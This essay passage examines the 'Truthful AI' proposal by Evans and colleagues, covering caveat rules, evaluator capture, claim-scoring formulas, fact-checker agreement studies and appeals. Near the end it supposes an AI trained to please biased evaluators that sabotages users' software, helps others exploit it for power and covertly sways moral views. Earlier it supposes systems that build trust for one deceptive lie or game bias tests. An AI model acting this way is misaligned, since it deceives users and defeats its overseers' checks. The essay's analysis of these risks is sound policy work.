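Somebody has to decide which claims need a caveat, and the Effective Altruism Forum commenter's objection that this decision is itself controversial applies here. In the same reply to Evans and colleagues, the commenter added that partisans may regard the other side's view as hate speech and reject it even with a caveat. Evans and colleagues also started a parallel discussion on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, where one participant thought that even much simpler questions would cause disputes, since some people believe in astrology or a flat Earth.

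Part of the answer is that if the evaluator wrongly treats a contested question as settled, AI systems can still voice the minority view, because a claim with a suitable caveat passes either way. The minority does lose equal treatment, since it has to mention that most experts disagree while the approved side may state its view flatly.

In the commenter's own example from the pandemic, social media platforms suppressed some posts that contradicted health authorities and labelled others as misleading, even though the authorities were often mistaken. Under the caveat rule, AI systems' statements would not have been suppressed, but they would have carried something like the labels.

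Evans and colleagues also offer a rough test of what is settled. They count a question as straightforward mainly when the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree on the answer, whether that takes a few minutes or years of training. Since only the views of those who have investigated count, the shape of the Earth is settled however many people think it is flat. The effect of minimum wages is not settled, because people who have studied it thoroughly still disagree.

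This is a better test than majority opinion, but people can still dispute who has investigated thoroughly. An astrologer, for example, may have studied astrology for thirty years. An evaluator could limit its discretion by naming the relevant experts before it knew their answers, then publishing how they voted. In some cases, though, the choice of experts would still decide the result. The test works well for the hat example, but it works badly when whole professions disagree about a question.

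Users could also ask the AI system whether a claim is controversial, what the best opposing argument is, and what might bias its answer. A reply in the discussion on Evans and colleagues suggested this but conceded that some people won't ask, that systems may not be able to answer well, and that the same political bias may affect their answers. Systems have become far more capable since 2021, which should improve their answers but doesn't help people who never ask.

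### What a caveat tells the listener

The paper's critic thinks that cautious wording sometimes makes a statement more misleading, not less, as the caveat rule assumes. Suppose an AI system with a long record of getting medical questions right says it has no idea whether a certain drug works, though the consensus is that it does. A listener may reasonably infer that the question is harder than it looks, or that the consensus is the product of groupthink. If the system had excellent evidence that the drug works, its cautious answer has misled her.

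The best answer is that "I have no idea" is a claim about the system, and it can be false. A system that says this despite having excellent evidence has stated a falsehood. Such falsehoods are hard to detect. Evans and colleagues concede that evaluators would have only indirect evidence for claims of this sort until they could reliably inspect what a system believes. Ren and colleagues' honesty test could supply some of that evidence.

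Listeners also learn to discount caveats. If a system is right 80% of the time when it says it has "very low confidence", regular users will start to read "very low confidence" as "probably true". The critic expects some people to use software that removes the caveats. Evans and colleagues similarly fear that caveats could become as common and as widely ignored as companies' terms of service. They expect users to find constant caveats irritating and to prefer systems that use them sparingly, which would give developers a reason to build such systems. That seems right, but a developer can also use fewer caveats by avoiding the subjects that require them.

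The rule leaves a loophole for skilled persuaders, however. A system could mention that scientists disagree and then spend an hour making a brilliant case for the flat Earth. What Costello and colleagues found about conspiracy theories makes this problem plausible. Evans and colleagues accept that cautious wording may not protect some users from skilled deception, and suggest that the standard could require a system to state the consensus whenever the system contradicts it. Each such requirement closes part of the loophole but also gives the evaluator more control over how AI systems present dissent.

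With that control, an evaluator that could not ban an opinion could still make it look disreputable through the caveats it requires. If every AI-written argument for one side of a debate has to include the words "most experts disagree", readers may learn to stop reading when they reach that phrase.

On a contested question, claims on both sides need a caveat, so neither side is singled out. A caveat is also a factual claim. A survey can usually show whether "most economists disagree" is true, and an evaluator that required this caveat when it was false would be making AI systems break the standard. This is a good reason to require an accurate description of the disagreement and to avoid fixed labels such as "disputed" or "misleading", which nobody can check. Requiring accuracy does not help a small minority that is right, because the damaging caveat would then be accurate.

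### From AI speech to human speech

Evans and colleagues accept that a standard limited to AI speech might spread further. They imagine that people could one day be expected to have their AI assistants confirm everything they say, and that these confirmations would be subject to the standard. They also imagine a norm that AI systems must voice whatever they are thinking, which would extend the standard to AI thought. They call the possibility of such spillovers "highly concerning" and want barriers against any unintended restriction of human speech.

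A more ordinary kind of spillover is that AI-drafted letters would include the caveats. Someone arguing that a higher minimum wage will not reduce employment can delete "many people disagree" in a few seconds, so the rule hardly restricts her, although plenty of people will leave the phrase in. The rule would be much worse for someone who depends on AI to translate her speech as she talks. A translator that adds caveats to her opinions is interfering with her speech, however the law classifies it.

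The obvious remedy is to treat such words as the user's own. Evans and colleagues handle fiction similarly, since they don't count a false sentence in a story as a falsehood if the system has made clear that it is telling a story. By the same reasoning, neither a system that says "here is a draft of your argument" nor a translator is making a claim about wages.

But a propagandist could then order ten thousand letters and sign each with a different name. Evans and colleagues discuss the related problem of AI systems that pose as people to escape the stricter rules. They suggest building on efforts to ban such impersonation, or certifying truthful AI so that an uncertified speaker can't credibly claim to be a certified system. When the stakes are high, people might prove that they are human by appearing on video in a resolution too fine to fake, though this was easier to imagine in 2021 than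 it is now. People would still be exempt from the stricter rules, but some would have to prove that they qualify.

Evans and colleagues suggest, as one benefit of truthful AI, that a social media platform or a user's own AI assistant might flag or even hide posts that a truthful AI system classifies as false. This is the most direct threat to human speech, since most of those posts would be by people. A reader who tells her assistant to filter what she sees is doing something close to choosing a newspaper, but a platform that hides a post from everyone because an officially approved system classified it as false is applying the AI standard to human speech. To keep its scope narrow, a standard would have to exclude this use explicitly.

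### What a narrow standard gives up

The reply from narrow scope is hardest to defend for propaganda, which hiding false posts was meant to counter. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that some benefits depend on AI systems addressing controversial topics. To counter propaganda, a system may have to contradict claims that large groups care deeply about. To improve democratic decisions, it probably has to address what voters are arguing about. These are also the subjects on which powerful groups would most want to control what counts as true, or to discredit the standard if they could not. An evaluator that avoids controversial topics is therefore safer, but it provides fewer of these benefits.

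Defenders of a narrow scope reply that AI can do a great deal of good outside contested questions. It can help search for a cure for cancer without anyone ruling on which religion is true, and voters benefit from accurate information on matters that nobody disputes. In the discussion of Evans and colleagues' work, one participant added everyday questions, such as whether a doctor has expertise in a particular specialty or whether you are likely to regret renting a particular flat. The participant argued that evaluators' bias would be unlikely to affect answers like these unless it was extreme.

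Another participant was not reassured, because a system whose training is shaped by biased evaluators may no longer be trying to tell the truth at all. It might be serving a political agenda, for example by slanting hundreds of harmless-looking answers in ways that damage someone's reputation, or it might have learned a strange way of reasoning that fails unpredictably. Slocum and colleagues found that models often used implanted falsehoods in related tasks, which gives this worry some support, although that is very different from corrupting answers about flats. The argument mostly favours a narrow standard, because an evaluator that never rules on contested claims has fewer ways to teach a system a political slant.

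A harder problem is that an official standard limited to uncontroversial subjects may add little. *AMA on Truthful AI* points out that developers already have reason to be accurate on these subjects, so the market may supply that accuracy without a standard.

A narrow standard would add most where the facts are clear but somebody profits from a falsehood that customers rarely notice, as with the sun hat. Evans and colleagues give the example of a used car in good condition. The owner knows it is in good condition but the buyer doesn't, so they may fail to agree on a price that would have suited them both. A truthful AI system that could vouch for the car would make the sale possible. The car's condition is not a partisan question, and the market alone does not solve the problem.

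The inequality from the previous section can show how much benefit is worth giving up for safety. Suppose again that a broad standard has a 10% chance of turning into censorship, so that it is worth adopting only if the harm would be less than nine times its benefit. Suppose also that narrowing the standard cuts the chance to 2%. The threshold then rises to 49 times the narrow standard's own, smaller benefit. If narrowing halves the benefit, this is 24.5 times the original benefit. The narrow standard's threshold stays above the broad one's until narrowing has removed about four-fifths of the benefit. These probabilities are invented, and the result depends on how far narrowing really reduces the risk. But the calculation suggests that a critic who is mainly worried about censorship should much prefer the narrow standard, even if it is disappointing.

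Evans and colleagues also suggest that having two standards could remove the need to choose. A strict "impartial" standard could cover systems that largely stay away from controversy, and a somewhat looser one systems that discuss it with caveats and avoid egregious untruths. People could trust the first group a great deal and the second a bit less. A dispute over a ruling on wages would then be less likely to damage confidence in AI statements about brakes.

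The narrow standard would still protect against some propaganda. Its rule against severe falsehoods covers plain inventions, such as a false date for an election, without requiring anyone to decide a political question. Much of the rest of propaganda works by selecting true facts and leaving others out. Even the broad form of the proposed standard allows that, so avoiding contested claims gives up less protection than it first appears.

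## The reply from rules of evidence

Even under a narrow standard, evaluators still have to interpret sentences, and the argument about PolitiFact's ratings of Trump and Biden showed how much a rating can depend on whether the evaluator reads a statement strictly or loosely.

Evans and colleagues' second reply is that a precise procedure leaves less room for bias. A fact-checker who rates a politician's sentence makes several judgements at once and publishes the result as a word or two, such as "half true". The proposed procedure would separate those judgements, so anyone who disagreed with a ruling could see which judgement had decided it.

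### From a text to a ruling

Evaluators would split a text into claims. "It will rain in New York, and it will not rain in San Francisco" contains two, and a book by an AI system might contain thousands. They would then check whether each claim is negligent, meaning that it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could have recognised this. They would read each claim in context, because earlier sentences can change its meaning or contradict it.

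Some claims are ambiguous. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height but not if it refers to volume. The evaluators would score each meaning separately, weight each score by how likely a listener is to understand the sentence that way, and add up the results. Evans and colleagues suggest leaving the interpretation to a separate process, so that all the evaluators judge the same claims.

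Evaluators score each meaning from 0 to 1. For a clear claim, the score is the probability that the claim is true. For a vague one, such as "It will happen around 2pm", it is a rougher measure of how close the claim comes to the truth. The evaluators may use everything they know when they rule, including facts that came out after the system made the claim.

Judging negligence with the same hindsight would be unfair, so evaluators ask what an AI system could have recognised at the time. They can compare the claim with the output of similar systems, as in the hat example. But there may be no similar systems for a new kind of product, and if every seller has the same reason to exaggerate, their systems may all make the same false claim.

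The evaluators could instead train a varied group of AI systems to predict the accuracy scores that evaluators give, and use that group as a benchmark. A claim would count as negligent only if the evaluators and the benchmark both scored it below a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the evaluators give a claim 0.1 and the benchmark gives it 0.7. The claim was probably false, but a competent AI system would have believed it, so the system that made it is not penalized. A separate rule covers probabilities. If the evaluators put the chance of an event at 10% and the benchmark puts it at 40%, a system that said 25% was not negligent, because it came closer to the evaluators' figure than the benchmark did.

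Few statements would get a full investigation. Cheap software could check any mildly suspicious statement by predicting what a full investigation would conclude, and the evaluators could save full investigations for cases where the prediction was very uncertain or somebody would pay for one. They could then afford to give each investigation a panel of experts, or a jury of ordinary people with enough time to learn the subject.

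Rulings would rest on evidence, not precedent, and many would stay provisional. Evans and colleagues want evaluators to keep re-examining these rulings even if no system repeats the claim in question. A shift in the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on what will turn out to be true, could prompt a review. Evaluators could cancel a penalty if the claim that brought it later proved true.

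This is a good answer to one kind of ossification. If a political movement got sympathetic judges appointed for a few years, their successors would look at the evidence again and would not have to follow the old rulings. It is a much weaker answer for the imagined society that treated fevers with leeches, because the evidence, as physicians then understood it, favoured leeches.

But precedent also restrains bias. A judge who has to follow earlier rulings can't easily read one party's "no guns" strictly and the other party's "cannot spread it" loosely. Evaluators should probably have to follow precedent on how to read sentences, but not be bound by it when deciding what is true.

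### Scoring many claims together

A certifier has to judge a whole system, which means combining the scores of many claims. If the certifier simply averages them, a large number of slightly doubtful claims can outweigh an outright lie. Evans and colleagues suggest a formula that gives more weight to the worst claims:

severity = (1 − accuracy)ᵃ

An obvious falsehood has an accuracy of 0 and a severity of 1, and a plain truth has a severity of 0. The exponent *a* determines the severity of claims in between. If *a* is 1, a claim that is 75% accurate has a severity of 0.25, so four such claims count as much as one obvious falsehood. If *a* is 4, each has a severity of 0.25⁴, or about 0.004, and it takes 256 of them to count as much.

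The value of 4 comes from a draft protocol for "counting microlies", which is not in the paper by Evans and colleagues but was posted in a forum discussion of it. The poster called the value a best guess, based on thinking through a few examples.

The guessed exponent can decide which system passes. Suppose one system states a plain falsehood once in every thousand claims and is otherwise exactly right, while a second, vaguer system never states an outright falsehood but is only 90% accurate on each claim. With an exponent of 1, the average severity is 0.001 for the first system and 0.1 for the second, so the second looks a hundred times worse. With an exponent of 4, the second system's average drops to 0.0001 while the first's stays at 0.001, so the first looks ten times worse.

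Evaluators have discretion in choosing the formula's exponent, but it wouldn't be much use to a censor. The same exponent applies to every claim on every subject, and evaluators can set it before they know which claims will come up. A company that sells a vague system has a reason to lobby for a high exponent, but a political party would gain little from a high or a low one.

The long critique of the paper raises a different problem, that the formula measures how false a claim is rather than how much damage it does. A system that says the United States has three billion people makes a larger error than one that says 370 million, but fewer people will believe the three billion figure.

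The critic gives an example of how leaving harm out of the standard could backfire. Suppose a system makes ten large errors and ten small ones in every 10,000 answers, and that each error does the same expected harm because people notice the large ones more often. The penalty is four units for a large error and one for a small one, so the total is 50. If the developer can halve one kind of error only by doubling the other, it will choose five large errors and 20 small ones, which lowers the penalty to 40 but raises the number of equally harmful errors from 20 to 25. The critic admits that this exact situation is unlikely. But leaving harm out of the standard does lead to some distortion of this sort.

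### Two readings of "no guns"

Weighting different meanings gives evaluators a more dangerous kind of discretion, because they must choose new weights for every ambiguous sentence. For example, the claim "There were no guns", about a riot where a few people had guns, has an accuracy of 0 if read literally, but might have an accuracy of 0.95 if read as "There were very few guns". These figures are illustrative.

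If the evaluators give the literal reading a weight of 0.4 and the loose one 0.6, the claim scores 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.57. If they choose 0.8 and 0.2, it scores 0.19. With a threshold of 0.5, the claim passes in the first case and fails in the second, although the evaluators' view of the facts is the same in both. The claim fails once the literal reading's weight rises above about 0.47, so in a close case a small change in the weights can change the result.

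The claim's severity also depends on whether the evaluators average the two readings before or after applying the severity formula. With the first set of weights and an exponent of 4, averaging first gives a severity of about 0.03, while applying the formula to each reading first gives 0.40, about twelve times as much.

The commenter who brought up PolitiFact in the discussion of Evans and colleagues made much the same complaint, that Trump was read strictly and Biden loosely. Evaluators could do this while following the procedure. Using the figures above, if they gave the literal reading a weight of 0.8 for Trump's sentence and 0.4 for Biden's, Trump's would score 0.19 and Biden's 0.57, even though the two sentences were equally accurate.

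A defender of the paper replied that a more precise process for assessing ambiguous statements could remove quite a bit of the subjectivity. The defender would have given Biden's statement a medium penalty and Trump's a medium-large one, and offered a scale of comparable wordings to explain the difference:

| | Guns at the Capitol | Vaccinated people and the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Not bad | "There were very few guns" | "cannot spread it to you in most cases" |
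| Fairly bad | "There were no guns" | "cannot spread it to you" |
| Worse | "There were no guns whatsoever" | "can never spread it to you" |

Trump's actual wording is in the bottom row and Biden's is in the middle one. The person who thought "cannot" was the stronger word argued that "I will not go to Liverpool this year" is very likely true of most people, while "I cannot go to Liverpool this year" is false. They saw no real difference between "cannot" and "can never". The reply was that "cannot" may be shorthand for a rule of thumb, and that "can never" is harder to read that way.

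Both sides have a point, but their disagreement over the word "cannot" is partly empirical, so thinking harder about the word is unlikely to settle it. Evans and colleagues tie the weight of a reading to what listeners would expect the speaker to say if asked for clarification. Evaluators could ask a thousand people what they would expect, and so estimate the weight to within about three percentage points. That would settle most cases, but not one where the literal reading's weight is close to 0.47.

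Evaluators would still have to decide whose understanding counts. Trump's supporters may hear "no guns whatsoever" as a figure of speech while his opponents hear a factual guarantee, and the reverse may be true of Biden's sentence. This is less of a problem with AI systems, which do not usually speak for a party. Evaluators could also test themselves for partisan bias by rating pairs of invented statements that differ only in which party they help.

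The procedure therefore turns a hidden judgement into a number that outsiders can check with their own survey, though some discretion remains. This should help a lot against honest bias but less against a captured evaluator, who could choose the survey's wording and respondents.

Splitting a text into claims creates another weakness. Three independent claims that are each 75% likely to be true have only a 42% chance of all being true. With a threshold of 0.5, a sales system could pass by stating them one at a time, but would fail if it combined them into one claim. The paper's critic imagines several AI systems each stating one fairly plausible piece of a falsehood, so that none states the whole. Reading claims in context helps when they all come from the same system, but not when the buyer has pieced them together from three systems.

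### How often fact-checkers agree

Fact-checking organisations already do much of what an evaluator would do, under less formal rules. If two of them usually give the same claim the same rating, discretion may not matter as much as critics fear.

The evidence on whether fact-checkers agree is mixed. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. According to the encyclopedia article *Fact checking*, she had 1,178 checks from PolitiFact and 325 from Fact Checker, but only 77 statements appeared in both, so about one check in ten had a counterpart. The two agreed fairly well on outright truths and falsehoods, but less well in the ambiguous middle of the scale.

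Lim's earlier draft sounded more pessimistic. Its abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), a post on an economics blog, gives the agreement as a Cohen's κ of 0.52 and calls this much lower than social scientists accept in their own coding. Cohen's κ is a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

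κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If two fact-checkers would agree half the time by luck, a κ of 0.52 means they agree 76% of the time. They do much better than guessing, but many speakers would get a different rating from the other fact-checker.

A much larger comparison gave a more favourable result. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, collected 11,639 checks by Snopes, another American fact-checking site, and 10,710 by PolitiFact, published between 2016 and August 2022. They used software to find claims that both had checked. Of the 749 Snopes claims with a match, the two sites gave 521 (69.6%) the same rating.

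Lee and colleagues then went through the other 228 by hand. In 98 cases the two organisations used different scales, since Snopes has extra labels such as "Scam" and "Satire". In 59 cases they had focused on different aspects of the claim, and in 57 the claims were similar but not the same. Timing explained nearly all the rest. The researchers found only one real contradiction in the 749.

This is good evidence that professional fact-checkers rarely contradict each other outright. It is weaker evidence against the worry about discretion, because the researchers set aside some of the differences that the worry is about. One of the 59 cases of different focus was a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated it false because members' salaries had not changed since 2009, while PolitiFact rated it only mostly false because their office budgets had gone up.

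The researchers reasonably treat this difference as minor, but it might not be minor in a regulator's formula. If "false" means an accuracy of 0 and "mostly false" means 0.25, an exponent of 4 gives severities of 1 and about 0.32. The same claim would bring about three times the penalty under one evaluator's rating as under the other's.

High agreement is also easier to reach when most of the claims are false. Only about 11% of PolitiFact's checks found a claim true or mostly true. If two fact-checkers each rated claims at random, calling 80% of them false and the rest true, they would agree 68% of the time. Real fact-checkers use more than two ratings, which makes chance agreement rarer, but it still inflates the raw percentage.

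Smaller studies suggest that agreement among fact-checkers depends on the subject. Lee and colleagues report that Amazeen found consistent verdicts on political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. Marietta and co-authors compared three fact-checkers on three broader disputes. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. These findings roughly fit the reply from narrow scope.

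Fact-checkers seem to differ most in which statements they check. The forum commenter also complained that fact-checkers can make a favoured politician look truthful by choosing the right statements, experts and standards of evidence. Rules for judging statements don't affect which ones are chosen, but someone evaluating an AI system could choose its statements at random, which is hard to do with a politician's. Evans and colleagues suggest searching a new system's first few hundred real conversations for falsehoods, if the users consent, even when nobody has complained.

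Other critics object to how fact-checkers use evidence. AEI, a Washington think tank, published a critique of rulings that rest on one economist's remark or on unnamed experts. It also cites Trump's comment that he had "stopped six wars", which PolitiFact rated mostly false. Nobody can observe what would have happened without him, so the critique calls the rating a difference of opinion.

The proposed procedure would handle this sentence better than a single rating does. Evaluators would split it into at least two claims, that six wars stopped and that Trump stopped them. They could check the first claim against news reports and definitions of war. An AI system could make the second claim with a caveat. The evaluators would have to show evidence for each part of the ruling, and a quotation from one economist would look weak.

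Fixed rules might also reduce drift. Poynter (2017), an American journalism institute, described giving a rating as an editorial method rather than a scientific one, and warned that editors' judgement may shift over the years. An exponent or threshold stays the same until someone openly changes it, though the weights could still drift.

Comparisons like these may get harder to make because there are fewer fact-checkers to compare. The Duke Reporters' Lab counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in its *2026 census* (2026), down from 464 in 2024. The *Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after its longtime writer left in July 2025.

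### What a good track record would look like

Another participant in the discussion of Evans and colleagues' paper thought that the PolitiFact example proved little either way. An institution that rules on many statements is bound to get some wrong, so a critic should ask how accurate it is across all of them, including the easy ones, and how it compares with the alternatives. The participant credited most of these points to Owain Evans, one of the paper's two lead authors. Defenders of prediction markets argue similarly. They accept that the markets sometimes do badly and claim only that other forecasting methods are no more accurate overall.

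The comparison with alternatives is surely right, since people who lose a flawed fact-checker may end up relying on something worse. But an overall average can hide the errors that matter for the Ministry of Truth objection. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 rulings, 20 of them on politically contested claims, and gets half of those 20 wrong and everything else right. It is 99% accurate overall but no better than chance on political claims. If all ten errors help the same party, it is behaving like a censor despite its high average.

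Evans and colleagues make much the same point about AI systems. A system is calibrated if the things it calls 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. It could achieve this by giving 90% to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false statement chosen to deceive people. They compare such a system to a person who is accurate about everything else to win trust for one high-stakes lie, and an evaluator could do the same.

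A more useful record would therefore count contested claims separately and note which side each error helped. Errors would become clear only after later evidence settled the claims, as it can with forecasts or early statements about a new disease. Nobody in the discussion had such figures for fact-checkers. A regulator could start collecting them on its first day, but it might take years to gather enough, and some claims will never be settled.

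### Credible is not the same as true

The critic is right that even with careful rules of evidence, a standard can only require credibility as judged by the evaluator. A procedure can produce consistent results that are wrong. For example, two fact-checkers who read the same newspapers may agree because they have made the same mistake.

The benchmark for negligence is meant to protect a system that could not have known better. It gives less protection here than it seems to, because the evaluators train it to predict their own scores. If they wrongly believe that a true claim is false, and have made related mistakes before, the benchmark will probably give the claim a low score too. With both scores below the threshold, the system is penalized for making a true claim.

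The critic would prefer to call a system that passes "credible" and not "truthful", so that people don't trust it too much.

Checking for consistency requires less of a view about what is true. Evans and colleagues suggest that when a system gives a false answer, automated questioners should ask it a series of follow-up questions. The system may make mistakes, but it must not invent further falsehoods to defend them, and it should revise its answer when given contrary evidence. This would be a good way to catch deliberate deception, since a liar has to keep later answers consistent with the original lie.

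Enforcing consistency works badly if the evaluator is mistaken. The critic points out that a system that must support a false but cherished belief, and also be consistent, will need other false beliefs to prop it up. The more strictly evaluators enforce consistency, the further the original error spreads.

How much this matters depends on how easily people can check the evaluator. A laboratory can measure the ultraviolet light that passes through a hat, so for that claim credibility should closely match truth. The two can differ much more when the evaluator has little to go on except expert opinion.

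### Evaluators who know less than the system

The procedure also depends on evaluators understanding a subject at least as well as the systems they judge. In 2021 Evans and colleagues thought this was not yet a problem, because a group of human experts could outperform AI on almost all questions. They also thought people mostly used AI to make predictions more efficiently rather than more accurately. Even when AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, gave an answer nobody could have guessed, scientists could test it in a laboratory.

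They expected this to change as AI improved, and the premise is weaker now that systems are far more capable. Suppose an evaluator marks a system's theoretical physics calculations against human experts' solutions, and a few of those solutions contain errors the system did not make.

The evaluator would then penalise true statements. Provisional rulings would help in physics, where experts can recheck a calculation and find the mistake, but economists can't check a claim about minimum wages that way. A panel of economists might be unable to tell a system that understood the labour market better than any economist from one that was confidently wrong.

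This leaves the evaluators with two bad choices. If they penalise claims that they can't verify, users lose the benefit of the system's better understanding. If they accept such claims, the system can lie freely. The caveat rule makes the first choice less harmful, because the system could still make the claim tentatively, but users would not learn that its confidence was justified.

Evans and colleagues see two ways to deal with statements people can't check. Evaluators could check how a developer trained a system instead of checking each statement, or they could use AI systems they trust to judge the ones they don't. The first approach depends on knowing which training methods produce truthful systems. Evans and colleagues say it is very unclear whether a system that learned to be truthful on questions people can check would also be truthful on the rest.

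The second could use a group of AI judges from different developers, in the hope that their biases cancel out. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If all five learned the same mistakes from the same text, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge. Modern language models learn from much of the same text, so the majority's accuracy is probably somewhere between 80% and 94%.

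Another possibility is to have AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, who may be able to follow arguments they could not have produced. The commenter who criticised PolitiFact doubted this too, citing work by the research organisation Ought, which had found it very difficult to design debates that bring out the truth when the debaters are not trying to tell it.

A political movement could also capture AI judges, by choosing software biased in its favour instead of sympathetic people. In one respect this would be easier to detect, because anyone with access to an AI judge could test it before its appointment on ten thousand pairs of statements that differ only in which party they favour. Such a test would be impractical with a human judge. But a developer who knew about the test could train the AI judge to pass it and still leave it biased on claims that have no obvious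 counterpart favouring the other party.

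## The reply from accountability and divided power

Precise rules do little to restrain an evaluator whose members want the wrong result. The third reply from Evans and colleagues is about who can challenge evaluators. Under a well-made standard, an AI developer could appeal against an evaluator's decision and could choose a different evaluator, while nobody in Oceania can appeal against the Ministry of Truth or choose a rival ministry.

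### Fighting a ruling

In a hypothetical case, a medical AI system tells patients that a popular arthritis drug probably raises the risk of a heart attack. The drug's maker complains, and several of the adjudicators, who used to work in the drug industry, are inclined to call the statement a negligent falsehood.

Evans and colleagues would give the system's developer a hearing. The developer could bring hospital records that the drug company left out of its complaint, so the adjudicators would hear evidence from both sides. They would also have to publish their reasoning, which would make quiet favouritism harder because any cardiologist could point out that they had ignored the hospital records or demanded stronger proof for the AI system's claims than for the company's. The developer could then appeal, so a few adjudicators friendly to the company could not decide the case alone. If later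 trials showed that the drug does damage hearts, the evaluators would cancel the penalty.

These are roughly the protections that a decent court offers, but they work only if the developer chooses to appeal. When a censor bans a novel, the author may lose years of work. An AI company that has to drop a warning about a drug loses almost nothing, and may find it cheaper to train the warning out than to pay lawyers. Patients bear most of the loss, and they never learn that the system used to give the warning. Appeals would probably do more good if outsiders, such as doctors and medical charities, could bring them too.

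Cancelling penalties has a similar weakness. If the fine is £1 million and the developer is 60% sure that later evidence will vindicate it, standing by the claim costs £400,000 on average, and at best the developer gets its money back. A reward for vindicated claims would give the developer something to gain, but it would also encourage companies to gamble on wild claims.

Somebody must also decide when a claim ruled false has turned out to be true, and a captured evaluator may never admit it. Evans and colleagues suggest using prediction markets to prompt reviews, which would help as long as the evaluator doesn't control the markets and can't ignore them.

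Published reasoning is harder to get from a certifier, because a certifier can fail a system without objecting to any particular statement. It could instead publish its test questions after using them, along with the answers it marked down. Outsiders would then notice if systems kept losing marks for mentioning the side effects of one company's drugs.

### Who has to agree

Dividing power between a certifier and an adjudicator also looks like a safeguard. A captured adjudicator could penalise statements but couldn't keep a system off the market. If it kept penalising systems the certifier had passed, the two bodies would be in open conflict, and journalists would probably ask why.

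But either body can restrict an AI system by itself, whereas two legislative chambers of equal power must both agree before a new law restricts anyone. If each body has an independent 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 19%, so splitting the job may make censorship more likely. To provide the protection that two chambers do, the law would have to require both bodies to agree, for example by allowing a penalty only if the certifier confirms that the statement was negligent.

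The same problem arises with several competing evaluators. Evans and colleagues think that having several might protect against capture and let the system respond quickly to new evidence, but they also warn that adding evaluators makes it more likely that some group will capture at least one. The forum commenter who thought almost every influential evaluator was already captured drew the opposite lesson, that the reason to have many is the hope that one of them has escaped capture.

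How much either point matters depends on whose approval an AI system needs. The table assumes five evaluators, independent of each other, and gives the chance that captured ones can block a claim that they all dislike:

| Approval needed to make the claim | Each evaluator has a 10% chance of capture | Each has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 41% | almost 100% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 99% |
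| Any one | 0.001% | 59% |

Someone who fears censorship should therefore want a system to need only one evaluator's approval, and the pessimistic commenter should want this most of all. But a dishonest developer will look for the most lenient evaluator. Even if each of the five has only a 10% chance of being captured, there is a 41% chance that at least one is, and its captors may be happy to approve profitable falsehoods. The calculation also depends on the evaluators being independent, because five evaluators appointed by the same minister provide little more protection than one.

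Evans and colleagues also mention regulatory markets, in which developers choose among private regulators overseen by the government. The government could withdraw a lenient regulator's licence, which would limit developers' ability to choose an easy one. It would not have to rule on statements about drugs or wages itself. But whoever controls the licences can put pressure on every regulator at once, so a political movement would try to capture the licensing office instead.

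### Wikipedia, academia and quick feedback

Evans and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could also be a crowd, modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets. These rely on many people who live far apart and may be hard to identify, so there is no small committee to bribe or replace.

In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter found this too optimistic, since many people complain of left-wing bias in Wikipedia and in academia, which is also decentralised. The commenter argued that open-source projects and prediction markets do better because their errors soon become clear. Programmers, for example, can quickly find out whether code works. No such test exists for a question like what causes unequal outcomes between two groups, and a prediction market can't settle it. The commenter thought we know very little about how to protect any evaluator from political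 capture in areas without quick feedback.

A defender of the paper accepted most of this and particularly liked the attempt to distinguish subjects where decentralised systems work from those where they don't. The defender still thought such systems were worth exploring, but admitted that in the paper's passage on them, "the two instances of 'might' are doing a lot of work". The defender's one reservation was that at least some academic disciplines seem to track the truth fairly well on complex subjects.

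That reservation matters because many academic questions can't be quickly checked against real-world outcomes. Geologists established the age of the Earth without a set date on which anyone's prediction would be proved right or wrong. Slow feedback probably makes capture easier but not inevitable, and how much people want a particular answer must matter too.

Wikipedia also shows how a decentralised system can lean one way without anyone taking it over. Its volunteers can cite only published sources, so, as Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia* points out, its coverage reflects the biases of the media, universities and other institutions that produce them. Those sources are much less dispersed than the editors. An AI evaluator that checked claims against respectable publications would have the same weakness, however many people worked on it.

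In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Larry Sanger wants Wikipedia articles to stop taking sides on divisive topics, even when one side dominates academia or the mainstream media. Sanger co-founded Wikipedia, so his complaint deserves some attention, but it isn't evidence of how often Wikipedia is wrong. His proposal is stricter than the caveat rule, which lets an AI system take a side.

### How captured is captured?

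Owain Evans replied to the commenter that capture is a matter of degree, and that researchers could ask what percentage of an evaluator's answers are wrong because of bias. He expected some evaluators to do much better than others, and hoped people would use this analysis to design evaluators for AI. He also thought most questions people ask AI systems don't depend much on politics, and compared this to asking what share of the sentences on Wikipedia are politically controversial.

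Counting sentences is a better way to argue about capture than trading anecdotes, but it probably makes the problem look too small. Far more people read a sentence about a presidential candidate than one about a beetle, so a fair count would weight each answer by its number of readers. Whoever decides which answers are wrong because of bias could also be biased. Later events can settle some of these cases, but mostly the ones where capture is least likely.

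The participant who feared biased evaluators replied that even a slight bias might be enough to train an AI system to serve a political agenda instead of telling the truth. The harm could go beyond slanted answers. For example, the system might put hidden weaknesses in software it writes for users, then tell other users how to exploit them to gain power. It might also push people's moral views in one direction through many small distortions.

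The first step of this argument is sound. Suppose an evaluator is wrong about 2% of claims and a developer trains a system to get its approval. A system that always tells the truth gets 98% approval, and one that predicts what the evaluator wants to hear gets 100%. Training will therefore tend to favour the second system, at least slightly. But a system that has learned to please an evaluator has no obvious reason to sabotage software, since the evaluator never asked for that. It would run a secret political campaign only if something in training turned the evaluator's slant into a goal that the system pursues elsewhere. That is possible, but the rejoinder does not show that it is likely.

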